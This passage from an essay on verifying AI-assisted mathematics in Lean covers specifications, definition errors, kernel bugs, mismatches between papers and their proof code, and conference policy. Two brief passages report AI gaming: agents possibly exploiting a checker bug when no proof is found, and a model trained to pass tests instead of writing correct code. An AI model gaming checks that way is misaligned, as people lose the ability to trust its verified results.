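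The statement of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much care a single line can need. The hypothesis is that whenever a certain function equals zero, the input has real part ½, apart from some known exceptions. The function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so the library assigns a value there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that the first formal version did not exclude the input 1, and that two mathematicians pointed out the risk that an assigned value of zero would make the formal statement false for a reason unrelated to the real conjecture. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission was harmless, but the present version excludes 1 anyway.

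### How much there is to read

To trust the Riemann proof, a person has to read about twenty lines, which contain the statements and the list of axioms. Five days after the release, another Anthropic employee published a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The shorter version helped little for anyone who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true, because the twenty lines they had to read barely changed.

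Other theorems need far more reading, since their definitions are not yet in Mathlib. The Xena Project gives figures for two of them:

| Theorem | Lines of proof | Lines that fix what the theorem means, taking Mathlib as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | About 20 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | None yet | Over 10,000 |

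Length and specialization also make definitions hard to check. The Xena Project reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification of finite simple groups. Checking 5,600 lines would take about 25 hours at 16 seconds a line, the pace of the reviewers who checked a small code change for Baum and colleagues. Those reviewers found only 59% of the defects.

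The Xena Project considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the classification's definitions are right. But this is evidence only that the definitions don't wrongly leave out a group, since the gap in the list would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. If a definition let in too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, so the proof would still work.

One way to guard against errors in definitions is to prove known facts about them. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups separately and proves how many elements each has. A computer could check a proof that these match the groups in the classification, and such a proof would be good evidence that both sets of definitions are correct.

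### Extra assumptions and faulty checkers

An author can also make a theorem easy by assuming it. Lean lets authors add axioms, and its placeholder "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. People therefore need to check the list of axioms a proof depends on, which Lean can print. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The remaining risk is a bug in the checker. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had omitted a check, and that Lean's developers had a fix an hour after someone reported the bug.

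Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile, since he knows of no case where one caught an error that had passed a kernel. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in the independent checker, and that the checker's developers had already fixed theirs. Someone using the checker's latest version would presumably have caught the error. A second checker, like a second human reviewer, helps most when it misses different errors from the first.

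Lean's developers have since added checkers with their own proofs of reliability. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler that builds con-leche could still contain bugs, so Lean also includes a version in another language. Breitner, who supervised con-leche's development, describes a worry that AI agents might exploit a bug when they can't find a proof, but had not seen an agent do so without being asked. The Riemann certification used several checkers for this reason.

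### When the words and the code differ

Readers usually see a theorem in a paper, but the Lean code may prove something else. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. *The Footprint Moved* describes a similar problem that Artificial Wasteland found on its own website. Six checkers accepted all 26 of its Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved.

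A Lean proof may establish the same theorem as a written proof by a different argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, whether or not the system followed the original steps. The paper shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. Lean can therefore verify a theorem while the accompanying written proof contains a mistake, so people who want to reuse the written proof's method have to check it.

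### Correctness without understanding

Knowing that a theorem is true is different from knowing why. The communities that certified the Riemann proof in a day still looked forward to others explaining its new ideas. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formal proof but warns that rushing to formalize everything could do lasting damage.

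STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes these rules as experiments:

- Each author may submit at most five papers.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- An author must explain each paper in a video.
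- Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how.

The organizers feared that too many papers would make proper discussion impossible. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 at each of the previous two conferences. STOC's public list has 1,665.

The video lasts 20 to 30 minutes, and the speaker must be a human author. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. They don't require reviewers to watch, although if the 99 committee members divided the videos among themselves, each would spend only about seven hours watching. The video is a weaker test than the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, because authors can prepare it with AI help and nobody asks them unexpected questions. It also can't replace checking the proof, since a speaker can clearly explain a false one.

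### Material without a formal specification

A proof checker needs a specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct. Most reports, legal documents and agent trajectories don't have one. Whether a drug halves the risk of stroke, for example, depends on what happened to patients and can't be proved from axioms. A computer can check the arithmetic in a report on the drug, but a person still has to judge whether the trial was sound.

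A lawyer could formalize parts of a contract, for example by entering every notice period into a program that reports conflicts. The program would catch the conflict between pages 4 and 71, but only if the lawyer recognized both clauses as notice periods. Other terms, such as "reasonable efforts", have no exact definition to enter. A faulty translation would do the same harm as the wrong official answers in the physics benchmark, because the program would compare everything with it. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, which is more precise than most legal writing.

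The same division appears in agent trajectories. In the airline example, the cabin-class rule is exact, so software could have blocked the offer that broke it. A rule for dealing sensibly with the customer's budget is harder to specify in advance.

Computer checking saves the most work when the specification is much shorter than the material and people can judge the specification reliably. For the Riemann proof, people check a specification of twenty lines instead of 17 million lines of proof. A full specification of a contract, however, might be as long as the contract and harder to read.

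Software tests are a partial counterpart to computer-checked proofs. Each test specifies what a program should do in a particular case, and a computer can run thousands of tests no matter how long the program is. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a web application whose developer defined success as passing the official test suites and formally proved only a few properties.

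Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to try. In the code that Fregnan and colleagues used, tests at membership levels 3 and 4 would pass despite the missing discount at level 2. No one could prove that the program follows the discount rule at every level until that mistake was fixed. Training can also teach a model to pass the tests rather than write correct code, as it did when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing easy tests.

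Some programs can have a complete proof, as con-leche does, because a short statement defines what they must never do. No such statement exists for the mail component in the opening example. Its developers could test that messages open and arrive in the right order, but they would miss the fault that damaged how people view their mail unless somebody had thought to test for it.
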